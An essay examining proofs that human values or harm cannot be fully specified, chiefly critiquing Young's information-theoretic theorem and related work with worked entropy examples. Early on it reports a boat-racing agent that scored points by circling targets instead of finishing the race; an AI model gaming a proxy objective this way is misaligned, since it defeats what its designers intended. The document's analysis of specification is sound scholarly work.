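# Proofs That Human Values Cannot Be Fully Specified: What They Establish

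## What a complete specification is and how a proof could rule one out

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Part of that work is specification, which means conveying to a system what people want. A specification may consist of written rules, a formula that scores outcomes, examples that people have labelled, or a model that has learned to predict human ratings. It is complete if it gives the right verdict in every situation it covers. Several researchers have argued, some of them with theorems, that no specification of harm or of human values can be complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove this for harm. Whether such a proof works depends on what counts as a specification and on which of several different obstacles the proof is about.

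### Objectives written by hand and objectives learned from data

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the system can take. A step consists of a state, the action chosen in it, and the state that follows. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is meant to produce a policy that collects a high total reward. The reward function is the specification, and even a flawless one can still yield a bad policy if the training goes wrong.

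More often the flaw is in the reward function itself. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored. The system learned to score well by circling around the targets, and it never finished the race. It had a proxy objective, scoring points, in place of the true objective its designers wanted, which was to finish the race well.

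When nobody can write down a good reward function, an algorithm can fit one to data, such as expert demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The result, called a learned objective, is still a proxy and can still be wrong. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) therefore puts reward functions, written principles and learned models of preference into one class. That is reasonable when the question is whether a specification is complete. But a proof about one member of the class does not necessarily apply to the others, because a model might learn from a billion documents what a programmer could not write down.

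### Early suspicions

The worry predates large-scale machine learning. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they need to make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one "which we really desire". Wiener saw the same danger in learning machines. One trained on a war game might win on points but sacrifice national survival if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted.

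In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. People value life, knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and much else, and these do not seem to reduce to one another. Yudkowsky infers that no short program captures them all and that programmers therefore cannot code them by hand, and proposes that systems learn values from people instead. Yudkowsky thus argues against short or handwritten specifications, which leaves open whether a long, learned one could be complete, though he worries that labelled data might leave some small, important part ambiguous.

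Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar conclusion from the economics of contracts. A complete contingent contract would fix what each party owes in every possible state of the world. Real contracts leave gaps. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. The reasons for these gaps are mostly practical: nobody thinks of everything, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some facts, and the parties may prefer to settle details later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers will routinely, and largely unavoidably, misspecify rewards. This claim is about cost and foresight, and is much weaker than a proof of impossibility.

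### Eight situations

A small example makes the stronger claims easier to examine. Suppose a system will face eight situations, each either harmful or harmless. The true objective is the correct labelling of all eight, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Suppose also that all 256 are equally likely before the system receives any message. These starting probabilities are the prior.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in the prior: it is the average number of bits needed to state which labelling is correct. For a quantity X whose possible values have probabilities p, the formula is

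H(X) = Σ p log₂(1/p).

Here the sum has 256 terms, each equal to 1/256 × 8, so the entropy is 8 bits. A designer who knows the labels can send an 8-bit message, one bit per situation, after which exactly one labelling remains and the specification is complete. The system's total ignorance at the start meant only that the message had to be 8 bits long.

Now let the message M have only 3 bits, which give the labels of situations 1 to 3. The other five labels remain open, so 2⁵ = 32 labellings fit. Conditional entropy, written H(X|M), is in the definition of *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) the expected uncertainty left in X once M is known. When N equally likely answers remain, it equals log₂ N, a rule that *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) derives in a more general setting. Here that makes 5 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

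I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) = 8 − 5 = 3 bits.

No cleverer 3-bit message does better, because a message cannot carry more information than its own entropy.

With five bits unknown, the error rate still depends on how the designer uses the other three. If the designer labels three of the eight situations and the system guesses the other five labels at random, it gets 5.5 of the eight right on average. The designer could instead split the situations into groups of three, three and two, and use one bit per group. For each group of three, the bit indicates whether most of its members are harmful. For the pair, it gives the label of the first member. The system applies each bit to the whole group and gets 6 right on average. In both cases five bits stay unknown, and the chance of getting all eight right is 1 in 32.

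If M is the system's only link to the true labels, the system cannot make up the shortfall with more computation. The data processing inequality implies that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;M) for any Z the system computes from M. The system may expand its 3 bits into a hundred-page rulebook or train a reward model on them, but the result still holds at most 3 bits about the labels. A system that can also consult a textbook on poisons has a second source, and the inequality does not limit what it learns from the two together to 3 bits.

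The prior matters just as much. Suppose everyone knows in advance that exactly one of the eight situations is harmful. Only eight labellings are then possible, the entropy is 3 bits, and a 3-bit message that identifies the harmful situation is a complete specification. So an impossibility proof of this kind has to establish how much uncertainty there is to begin with and how little of it any available message can remove. It must show that H(X|M) stays above zero for every message the designer could send, not just that H(X) is above zero.

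Description length is a property of a single object, so it can be defined without a prior. With a million situations instead of eight, a very short program can produce the labelling "all harmless", while a labelling without any pattern takes about a million bits to describe. (With only eight, the programming language's fixed overhead is much larger than the difference.) *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) applies this idea by treating a formal specification as a program that checks whether other programs comply. It reports a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines of code. Even if the conjecture is true, a million lines is a finite length, and software companies maintain longer programs.

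### Four claims that get run together

The claim that human values cannot be fully specified may rest on any of four arguments, each requiring a different remedy.

One claim is that too little information reaches the system, as with the 3-bit message. More bits would fix this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a theorem of this type, which gives the minimum mutual information between the true reward function and the proxy that the system needs to perform above a certain level. Such a bound proves impossibility only when combined with a further argument that nobody can supply that much information. Changing values can also leave the system with too little information. If the correct label of situation 5 flips next year, today's message may carry no information about the flip, and the designer has to send another. Spizzirri accordingly objects to specifications that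 have stopped updating, not to specification as such.

A different problem arises when the data fit several objectives equally well. Suppose the system receives a million labelled examples, all drawn from situations 1 to 3. The same 32 labellings still fit, and another million such examples would not rule out any of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this problem for reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them, though a different kind of data could help.

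Often, though, the ambiguity is harmless. A system that will only meet situations 1 to 3 does not need the other five labels. According to Skalse and colleagues, the data suffice for a purpose exactly when any two reward functions that match on the data also give the same result for that purpose. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the reward function but not the best policy.

Spizzirri defends a more radical version, which starts from Hume's point that facts alone never entail what ought to be. A person may pick option A over option B out of deep conviction, on a whim, out of conformity or by misunderstanding, and the record of the choice is the same each time. Spizzirri holds that no amount of behavioural data can show which explanation is right. That seems too strong for whims and misunderstandings, which a researcher can often detect by explaining the options and asking again.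 The researcher would still have to get from what people choose to what they ought to choose, which is difficult because it requires deciding what the true objective is.

Another claim is that no procedure can check whether a system complies with its specification. With eight situations, checking takes eight comparisons. A system whose input has 300 yes-or-no features faces 2³⁰⁰ situations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to check one by one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles. A question is undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case, and intractable if a procedure exists but takes impossibly long. Neither obstacle affects whether the specification is complete. For example, "Never print the word *yes*" is a complete specification,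 but the halting problem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program obeys it.

The last claim is that no consistent target exists. If two people disagree about situation 5 and both verdicts count as right, none of the 256 labellings is correct, and a message of any length is useless. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for something like this from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than which. The simplest of them uses four conditions:

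- Some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
- Making everyone happier while adding further people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- If the worse-off group in an unequal population is large enough, an equal population of the same total size, at a welfare level between the two groups, is at least as good.
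- Of two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everybody is happier than everybody in the other is better.

We start with the very happy population from the first condition. We make its members happier still and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which is no worse by the second condition. Next we give everyone the same welfare, just above that of the added people, which is at least as good by the third. Then we raise everyone's welfare very slightly, which is strictly better by the fourth. The resulting huge population of lives barely worth living is therefore better than the very happy one, which the first condition forbids. So no ranking of all possible populations satisfies all four conditions.

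Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the conflict, because the supervisors' own choices between pairs of outcomes reflect the same conflicting principles. Some philosophers give up one of the conditions, but Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so widely. Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead. It may leave some pairs unranked, in which case at least two of the conditions hold only uncertainly. Or it may attach probabilities to its rankings, in which case a cycle of n steps gives at least one condition a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. The cycle here has four steps, so that chance is at least one in four.

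The theorem holds for complete rankings. To conclude from it that human values cannot be specified, one must also assume that the true objective includes all four conditions and ranks every pair. A person who rejects one of the conditions may still have a consistent objective. And if what people want leaves some pairs unranked, a specification that leaves the same pairs unranked is complete.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) merges several such claims. It presents five "pillars of impossibility" as confirming a single conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The pillars include the claims that verifying a policy's safety is computationally hard, that training data on rare disasters is unobtainable, and that safety rules hold more information than a network can store. But each pillar needs its own premises and supports only its own conclusion. Even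 if verification is hard, for example, the rules could still be short enough to store, and a safe policy could still exist.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Many of these theorems are worst-case results, which establish that some bad case exists but not how common it is. Suppose the designer in the example has 7 bits. There are then 128 possible messages for 256 labellings, so at least 128 labellings come out wrong under any code, whatever the prior. If all labellings are equally likely, the designer fails at least half the time. But if 99 per cent of the probability lies on 128 of them, a code built for those fails 1 per cent of the time.

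A worst-case theorem therefore supports a claim about typical cases only when combined with a premise about probabilities. Großmann (2026), who is generally pessimistic about guarantees, likewise concedes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the hardness theorems do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify. Yao counts an agent as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, so one bad input among 2³⁰⁰ is a failure. This standard may be far too strict for a system that receives ordinary inputs. It is more reasonable where an attacker is looking for the bad input, or where the system's own search for high reward tends to lead it there, because an input that is rare among all possible inputs then need not be rare in use.

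## The claim that harm can never be fully specified

Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, aimed for more than a worst-case result in the January 2025 paper on harm. Its central theorem covers every specification of harm, and Young applies it to written rules, learned preferences and any amount of training data. Young compares the entropy of the correct harm verdicts with the mutual information between those verdicts and the specification. If the mutual information is always smaller than the entropy, every specification leaves out some information about the correct verdicts.

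### Four levels of specification

Young turns to information theory after rejecting three simpler ways to specify harm. The simplest is a function that marks each state of the world as harmful or harmless. Young argues that this is circular because nobody can lay out the possible states without already knowing what harm is. Context also matters, since chemotherapy may be right for a patient who can be cured but wrong for one in palliative care. Defenders of such a function can also dismiss any counterexample as "not truly harmful".

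The charge of circularity seems wrong. An engineer can describe a road scene by positions and speeds without using any concept of harm. The chemotherapy example shows only that the state was described too coarsely, since adding the prognosis and the aim of the treatment distinguishes the two patients. Philosophers have also proposed definitions that do not mention harm. On the counterfactual account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts to AI systems, a decision harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. This definition isn't circular, but it leaves the hard problem of defining "better off", and the paper assumes a two-valued measure of benefit that experimenters can track.

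The worry about dismissed counterexamples is more serious. Großmann similarly worries that if nobody fixes the intention before the outcome, people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, as a written specification does.

At the second level, the specification predicts harm, for example by giving a tweet an 80 per cent chance of causing distress. Young objects that checking the prediction requires the definition that was missing at the first level, and that harm is often discovered late, as when people learn years after deployment that an algorithm was biased. Großmann imagines an AI system inventing the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did great damage, a standard based on all eventual consequences would condemn the invention, even though it looked fine given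 everything known at the time. Negligence law avoids this by judging an act on what people could have known when it was done. A specification can do the same, so it can judge an act without waiting to see all its consequences.

The third level is a rule system, with a domain of actions, a set of categories and rules that assign actions to categories. Young compares proving that the rules cover all harms to solving the halting problem, but gives no proof. Young adds that the categories change. A robot may follow every rule and still cause psychological harm because nobody had made that a category. Rulebooks do fail in this way, but the example shows only that one rulebook was incomplete. Young tries to settle whether a better one could be complete at the fourth level.

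### The theorem and its proof

Let O be the correct classification of states as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. Young's theorem is that whenever O is external to the specification system,

I(O;I) < H(O).

In I(O;I), the first I stands for mutual information and the second for the specification. In a two-line proof sketch, Young argues that O contains information that is not in I, because O is external to the system. Perfect capture would require I(O;I) = H(O), in which case I would fully determine O. That contradicts the first claim, so the inequality must be strict. Young compares this to a map, which cannot contain all the information about its territory.

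By the definition of mutual information, the gap H(O) − I(O;I) is the conditional entropy H(O|I). The theorem is therefore equivalent to H(O|I) > 0, which means that some uncertainty about O remains once I is known. The proof assumes this in its first line, when it goes from "external" to "contains information that is not in I", and the remaining steps only rearrange terms. If "external" means "not fully determined by the specification", the theorem is true, but it only restates the assumption that the specification is incomplete.

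The same mistake affects what Young writes about other research. Young grants that formal verification can reduce H(O|I) but holds that it cannot eliminate H(O) − I(O;I), although the two expressions are equal. Young also argues that reducing uncertainty can never close the gap, because the gap comes from external reference, not limited knowledge. But the gap is an amount of uncertainty, so a large enough reduction closes it.

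### The speed limit

If "external" has its ordinary meaning, that something outside the system settles what is correct, then the theorem is false. For example, a transport authority sets the speed limit on a road, not a car's controller. Suppose the controller starts with eight equally likely values for the limit, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. If the manufacturer then sends it a 3-bit message that identifies the limit, the mutual information is also 3 bits and H(O|I) is zero. The limit is as external as before, since the authority can still change it tomorrow. A million stretches of road would need three million bits, less than half a megabyte.

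The manufacturer could also send the rule "never exceed the number on the last sign". It contains no information about any particular limit, so by Young's measure it captures nothing. Yet the car can apply it correctly on every properly signed road, because its camera supplies the number. For a system that can look things up, the uncertainty that matters is what remains given both the specification and the observations, but the theorem accounts only for the specification.

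The proof uses only externality, which speed limits share. Harm is much harder to specify than a speed limit, because no authority publishes the correct verdicts and they cover far more than roads, but the proof uses neither fact. The comparison with maps fails for a similar reason. A map can mark every motorway junction while leaving out nearly everything else about its territory, and a specification of harm likewise needs only the verdicts.

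### What is random?

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, but Young defines O as a function from states to verdicts without giving a distribution. A single fixed labelling has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero. The theorem would then require mutual information to be negative, which is impossible. A fixed text also has zero entropy, and therefore zero mutual information with anything, so an excellent safety manual and a shopping list would get the same score.

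There are two natural repairs. The first spreads probability over many possible labellings and lets the message depend on which one is correct, as in the example with eight situations. The second keeps the labelling fixed and draws a situation at random, so that O is the correct verdict on that situation and I is the system's verdict. Young's numerical example fits the second repair. People label 1,000 medical triage scenarios, the labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and the system's predictions share 0.4 bits of information with them. Young writes that the remaining gap of 0.4 bits "falsifies perfect alignment".

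It does, for that system and those scenarios. But if each scenario has a correct verdict, a table of all 1,000 verdicts has no gap. So the theorem fails under this repair too, unless we add the assumption that nobody could ever compile the table.

Young also calls the framework directly falsifiable and proposes testing the claim that I(O;I) ≤ H(O). No measurement could refute this inequality, because it holds for any two random variables. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, use mutual information to compare an algorithm's labels with the true ones. They give the same upper bound, and a labelling compared with itself reaches it.

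### The data processing inequality

A three-page restatement, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It now treats O and I explicitly as random variables and adds the condition that H(O) is above zero, which is meant to cover concepts that are ambiguous or depend on context. It still doesn't give a distribution. The paper presents the strict inequality as following directly from the data processing inequality and the externality of O, regardless of the learning algorithm or the amount of data.

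Suppose the system's designers learn about O only through some data D and derive the specification from D. The data processing inequality then gives

I(O;I) ≤ I(O;D) ≤ H(O).

Each sign means "at most", so both can be equalities, as they are when the transport authority gives the manufacturer the exact limit. Proving a strict inequality requires showing that the data leave something undetermined or that the specification loses some of what the data contain. The data processing inequality cannot show either, so the argument again depends entirely on externality.

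Young is right that a better learning algorithm cannot get around this inequality, but the remark about the amount of data is misleading, because more data can raise I(O;D). Suppose a situation is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and each rater independently gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits after one rating, 0.14 bits after three and 0.0015 bits after eleven. It never reaches zero, so the strict inequality holds for any finite number of raters. With eleven ratings, however, a majority vote is wrong about three times in 10,000.

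Young concludes from this and a separate argument about computational difficulty that developers should add physical limits on an AI system's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Such limits are sensible even without an impossibility theorem, because software occasionally fails. A device that caps a robot arm's force at a level chosen by a regulator is another example of an externally chosen limit that a designer can specify exactly.

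### The safety-capability ratio

Young divides the mutual information by the entropy and calls the result, I(O;I)/H(O), the safety-capability ratio. Young interprets a higher ratio as better alignment and a lower one as more danger, and proposes closer scrutiny and restrictions for systems with low ratios. Statisticians already knew this ratio as the uncertainty coefficient, though Young presents it as a new metric. The denominator is reasonable. Jerdee and colleagues also recommend dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone, because the usual alternatives depend on the algorithm's own output, which biases the comparison.

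The trouble is in the numerator. Mutual information measures how well someone could infer the correct verdict from the system's verdict, which is different from whether the system's verdict is correct. Take 1,000 scenarios of which 243 are harmful, and compare five systems:

| System | Harmful scenarios it misses | Harmless scenarios it flags | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every verdict correctly | 0 | 0 | 1 |
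| Swaps every verdict | 243 | 757 | 1 |
| Catches all harm, with some false alarms | 0 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Calls everything harmful | 0 | 757 | 0 |
| Calls everything harmless | 243 | 0 | 0 |

The system that is wrong every time gets a perfect score and beats a cautious one that never misses a harm. In *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, Hu, He and Yuan (2011) prove more generally that, for a family of scores based on mutual information, a system that has to classify every case scores 1 only if its verdicts are all correct or would be if the labels were swapped. They also show that a system can give more correct verdicts and get a lower score. For example, with 500 harmful and 500 harmless scenarios, a system's ratio falls from 0.28 to zero when its accuracy rises from 20 to 50 per cent in both groups.

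The ratio also does not reflect which errors are worse. In the same balanced set, missing 100 harmful scenarios gives a ratio of 0.61, and so does raising 100 false alarms. Hu and colleagues point out that in medicine, missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm about a healthy person.

Jerdee and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which an algorithm puts every object in its own group. The usual calculation gives it the highest possible mutual information, although its output reveals nothing about the true groups. The equivalent in the triage example would be a system that answers each scenario with a serial number. Their corrected measure also counts the information needed to match the algorithm's groups to the true ones, which reduces the score to zero. But they consider it an advantage that swapping labels leaves the measure unchanged. That makes sense for an algorithm that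 sorts people into unnamed communities, but the purpose of a harm specification is to determine whether a system calls something "harmful" or "harmless".

Young's way of estimating the denominator has a separate problem. Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree, and interprets 0.8 bits as high disagreement. But a set of scenarios of which 24.3 per cent are harmful has an entropy of 0.8 bits even if all raters agree on every one:

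0.243 log₂(1/0.243) + 0.757 log₂(1/0.757) ≈ 0.8.

Suppose instead that the raters split over every scenario, with 24.3 per cent of them calling it harmful each time. The labels again have an entropy of 0.8 bits. A system can match every label from unanimous raters and reach a ratio of 1, but here the ratio is zero, even for a system that predicts the 24.3 per cent exactly, because knowing the scenario doesn't help to predict what a randomly chosen rater will answer. The two cases differ in the conditional entropy of the label given the scenario, which is zero for the unanimous raters and 0.8 bits for the divided ones. A study of disagreement about harm should report this conditional entropy.

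### Semantic entropy and the three conjectures

Young gives a deeper reason for the gap, which is that words such as "harm" and "fairness" have several meanings. Young assigns each concept a probability distribution over its possible meanings and calls the entropy of this distribution its semantic entropy. (Other researchers use the same term for uncertainty in the output of language models.) If "harm" means physical injury with probability one half, and emotional distress or economic damage with probability one quarter each, its semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. For a system that handles several concepts, Young adds up their entropies and calls the total H(S).

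A specification can be unambiguous even if it contains an ambiguous word. "Bank" may mean a lender or the side of a river, but a lawyer drafting a contract can remove the ambiguity by adding one word. If a designer knows which of the three meanings of "harm" applies, stating it takes 1.5 bits on average. The sum H(S) is also doubtful, because it counts the same uncertainty twice if "harm" and "damage" always change meaning together. Young concedes that the measure may miss some aspects of conceptual uncertainty and that the framework gives little guidance on how much semantic entropy a concept has.

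Three conjectures follow, each with a short supporting argument. According to the one called Semantic Incompleteness, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the ground truth if H(S) is above zero. Young supposes that alignment is perfect, so that the mutual information equals H(O). Young then argues that H(O) is at least H(S) by the data processing inequality, so it is above zero, and that the mutual information is therefore less than H(O). This last step does not follow, because the mutual information can equal H(O) even when H(O) is above zero. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a card, the result has 1 bit of entropy and shares 1 bit with the card. The claim that H(O) is at least H(S) is also unsupported, because the data processing inequality compares amounts of mutual information, and Young does not show that the verdicts determine what the words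 mean.

Löbian Uncertainty is the conjecture that an agent cannot fully trust its own criteria for alignment when semantic entropy, H(S), is above zero. Young appeals to Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But this holds however clear the theory's vocabulary is, so it does not depend on semantic entropy. It also concerns a different kind of trust. A system needs evidence about people to find out whether it has understood what they mean by "harm", and a proof of its own consistency would not provide that evidence.

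The remaining conjecture, No Free Lunch for Semantics, is that no finite learning process can give an agent a complete model of a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. It is the conjecture most relevant to learned objectives. Young supports it with the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning without prior assumptions, and takes the theorem to mean that convergence cannot be guaranteed without infinite data.

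A biased coin is a good test because its two outcomes can stand for two meanings of a word. If the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time, its entropy is about 0.88 bits. Yet anyone can estimate the bias as closely as they like by counting the heads in enough tosses. The typical error is about half a percentage point after 10,000 tosses and a twentieth of a point after a million. So a concept can have positive entropy and still be learnable to any desired accuracy.

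The same holds for more than two meanings. According to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020), a sample of a size proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate a distribution over d possible outcomes to within ε with a fixed probability of success, even if the entropy is not zero. With infinitely many outcomes, no single sample size works for every distribution. The closest true version of the conjecture may be that if "harm" has infinitely many possible meanings and nothing is known about their frequencies, nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough.

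Even if "complete" means exact, finite data can sometimes be enough. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, give an algorithm for learning a coin's bias that sees one toss after another and may revise its guess at any time. Under some restrictions on the possible biases, it settles on the exact value after finitely many tosses with probability 1. An early version of their work covered every bias that a program can compute to any precision, but Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, proved that impossible. The corrected theorem does cover all coins whose bias is a fraction such as 3/10.

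Even when this works, the learner never knows that it has reached the final answer. If a complete model requires certainty after a finite sample, the conjecture is true of the coin. But it is also true of a coin that always lands heads, which has zero entropy, because even a million heads in a row do not rule out a bias of 0.9999999. The lack of certainty therefore does not depend on semantic entropy.

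### Young's replies to objections

Young anticipates the objection that everyone already knew this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) had already called a complete specification of preferences "impractical, if not impossible". Young replies that the new contribution is a proof that the difficulty is unavoidable, and that nobody, as far as Young knows, had written down the mathematics. But the proof assumes what it sets out to show, so the older, more cautious wording is still better supported.

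Young responds to the possible criticism that the paper is philosophy presented as mathematics by saying that the ratio gives testable predictions and guidance for design. But the ratio cannot distinguish a perfect system from a perfectly wrong one, so it gives poor guidance. Young also considers doctors, who make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm, and argues that AI systems differ because they act faster, on a larger scale and in every domain, and have no inherent grounding in human values. These differences are a good reason to worry more about gaps in the specifications of AI systems, but they are not evidence that the gaps must exist.

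Another possible way to avoid this result is to let the specification change along with the truth, or to combine rules with learning. Young insists that the gap would persist, but gives no argument beyond the theorem. Young concedes that the proof relies on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge, and that a simple split into harmful and harmless leaves out degrees of harm and competing values.

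### Three readings of "external"

Young's argument has some intuitive force, probably because harm is external in more ways than a speed limit is. The designer may not know the correct verdicts, people's labels may be noisy, or there may be no correct verdict at all. Each possibility supports a true statement weaker than the theorem.

A specification cannot convey verdicts that its designer does not know, unless it directs the system to a source that can supply them. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The work is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar binding. No designer could have listed that pathogen as a danger beforehand. A rule such as "check whether known pathogens use this interaction" would cover it, but only if someone had thought of this kind of danger and news of the pathogen reached the system. The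 specification therefore has a real gap, and its size depends on what people know and what the system can find out.

A later paper by the same author, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), treats this kind of gap much more carefully. It describes a hidden fair bit that determines the labels in one region, while all the training data come from a second region, where the labels are unrelated to the bit. More data from the second region never reduce the one bit of uncertainty, but a single observation from the first removes it. The system whose labelled examples all came from situations 1 to 3 was in the same position.

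Noise in the right region slows learning but doesn't stop it. When each observation there is correct 90 per cent of the time, Young's bound on the remaining uncertainty is multiplied by 0.6 with each observation. Data from the right region may also be rare. If a system must judge whether a drug harms children, and only one patient in a million is a child, it needs about a million ordinary cases before the data help much. This is a good reason to seek out unusual cases. It also contradicts the idea that a gap must persist simply because the truth is external.

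Noisy labels limit how well any specification can predict individual ratings, but people can easily mistake this for a limit on specifying the correct verdict. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds a similar confusion in machine learning, where researchers use one term both for the spread in the data and for the uncertainty that a model would still have after unlimited data. With the biased coin, the next toss stays unpredictable even as the uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero. Similarly, many independent raters can leave almost no doubt about a verdict even though each of them sometimes errs. But if they all make the same error, such as overlooking a slow-acting poison, more ratings only make the wrong verdict look more certain, and correcting it requires studying the poison itself.

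Finally, the philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that an act can be worse for a person than one alternative and better than another, but that there is no further fact about whether it harms the person. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard view that an act can simply harm someone. If Norcross is right, a specification that labels every act "harmful" or "harmless" will be wrong, because neither label is correct. But a specification that compares each act with its alternatives could still be complete.

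Young's main example, a triage decision whether to treat five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient, may be a case of this kind. One rule minimises total harm and another minimises the worst harm to any individual, and Young holds that the concept of harm does not settle which is right. A hospital can still adopt either rule and state it exactly. It can also write that both options are acceptable, which is the complete and correct answer if neither is less harmful.

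## Counting arguments: most possible value functions are too long to write down

Young's proof treats harm and a single speed limit alike because it doesn't depend on how much there is to know about each. A counting argument takes that amount into account. A k-bit specification is a string of k zeros and ones. There are 2ᵏ such strings, and each can specify at most one objective. If there are more than 2ᵏ possible objectives, some have no k-bit specification.

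Suppose a system describes every situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a child is present or whether the action is reversible. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. Each can be labelled harmful or harmless, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible labellings, a number with 315,653 digits. Texts of 10,000 bits, or about 200 words of English, can specify at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, which is one in 2¹⁰³⁸⁵⁷⁶.

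Tolerating some errors helps little. If a fraction e of the verdicts may be wrong, a typical labelling still takes about 1 − H(e) bits per situation, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With 10,000 bits for 1,048,576 situations, e is about 0.44, so the best possible text gets about 56 per cent of the verdicts right, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

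The argument also covers learned objectives. A trained reward model is a file of parameters, and a file of k bits can hold only one of 2ᵏ models, whether a programmer or a training algorithm wrote it. A complete list of verdicts fits in a file of 131 kilobytes for 20 features and 137 gigabytes for 40, but no file could hold one for 300.

### Labellings that follow a rule

The rule "harmful if feature 3 holds and feature 7 does not" determines all 1,048,576 verdicts. If the designer and the system have agreed that the rule will have this form, there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possibilities, so 9 bits are enough to specify one. If a rule may require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, there are 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, and 32 bits are enough.

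Agreeing on the form of the rule also makes it much faster to learn. In a 2008 essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky considers a case with 40 yes-or-no features. If the rule has this restricted form and each example eliminates half of the remaining candidates, 64 examples identify it. A learner that considers every possible labelling would have to see all of the more than a trillion possible situations. But the restricted learner can never find a rule that doesn't fit the form, such as "harmful if feature 3 or feature 7 holds."

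The counting argument is therefore sound, but it is about typical labellings. To conclude that nobody can write down human values, we would also have to show that those values resemble a labelling picked at random.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao argues that safety rules are too long for any network to hold. The argument starts from what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules a system should follow. But to learn those rules safely, the system needs examples that mark their boundaries in every context, and according to Yao, producing such examples requires a complete list of the rules.

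That last step is wrong because people can label examples of a rule they cannot state. For instance, they can recognise a cat in a photograph without being able to write a rule for recognising cats. El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The examples also don't have to cover every context if the learner makes the right assumptions about the form of the rule. The main danger is that those assumptions are wrong and nobody notices.

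One of the paper's two information-theoretic theorems states that even the shortest description of a safe policy is too long to fit in the space any feasible network has for safety rules. It rests on three premises: safety consists of very many independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos; these rules can hardly be compressed; and a network cannot store them all without losing general ability. The conclusion follows easily, but Yao supports the premises with only a few sentences and does not estimate the length of the rules or the capacity of a network.

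A rough calculation suggests that the rules would fit in a large network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act is 144 pages long. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 430 kilobytes, so a hundred thousand laws of that length come to 43 gigabytes before compression. A network with a trillion parameters can hold 125 gigabytes even if it stores only one bit in each, and it could also look laws up instead of memorising them. The lengths of independent rules add up, so a million unrelated rules of 1,000 bits each take 125 megabytes. The enormous numbers in the counting argument arise only when every situation needs its own independent verdict.

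The other theorem concerns how rare safe policies are. If a network can implement N different functions and only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N. That is true, but Yao's example of the single safe function always outputs zero, which is about the shortest description a function can have. So this theorem doesn't support the claim that safe policies take a lot of space to describe.

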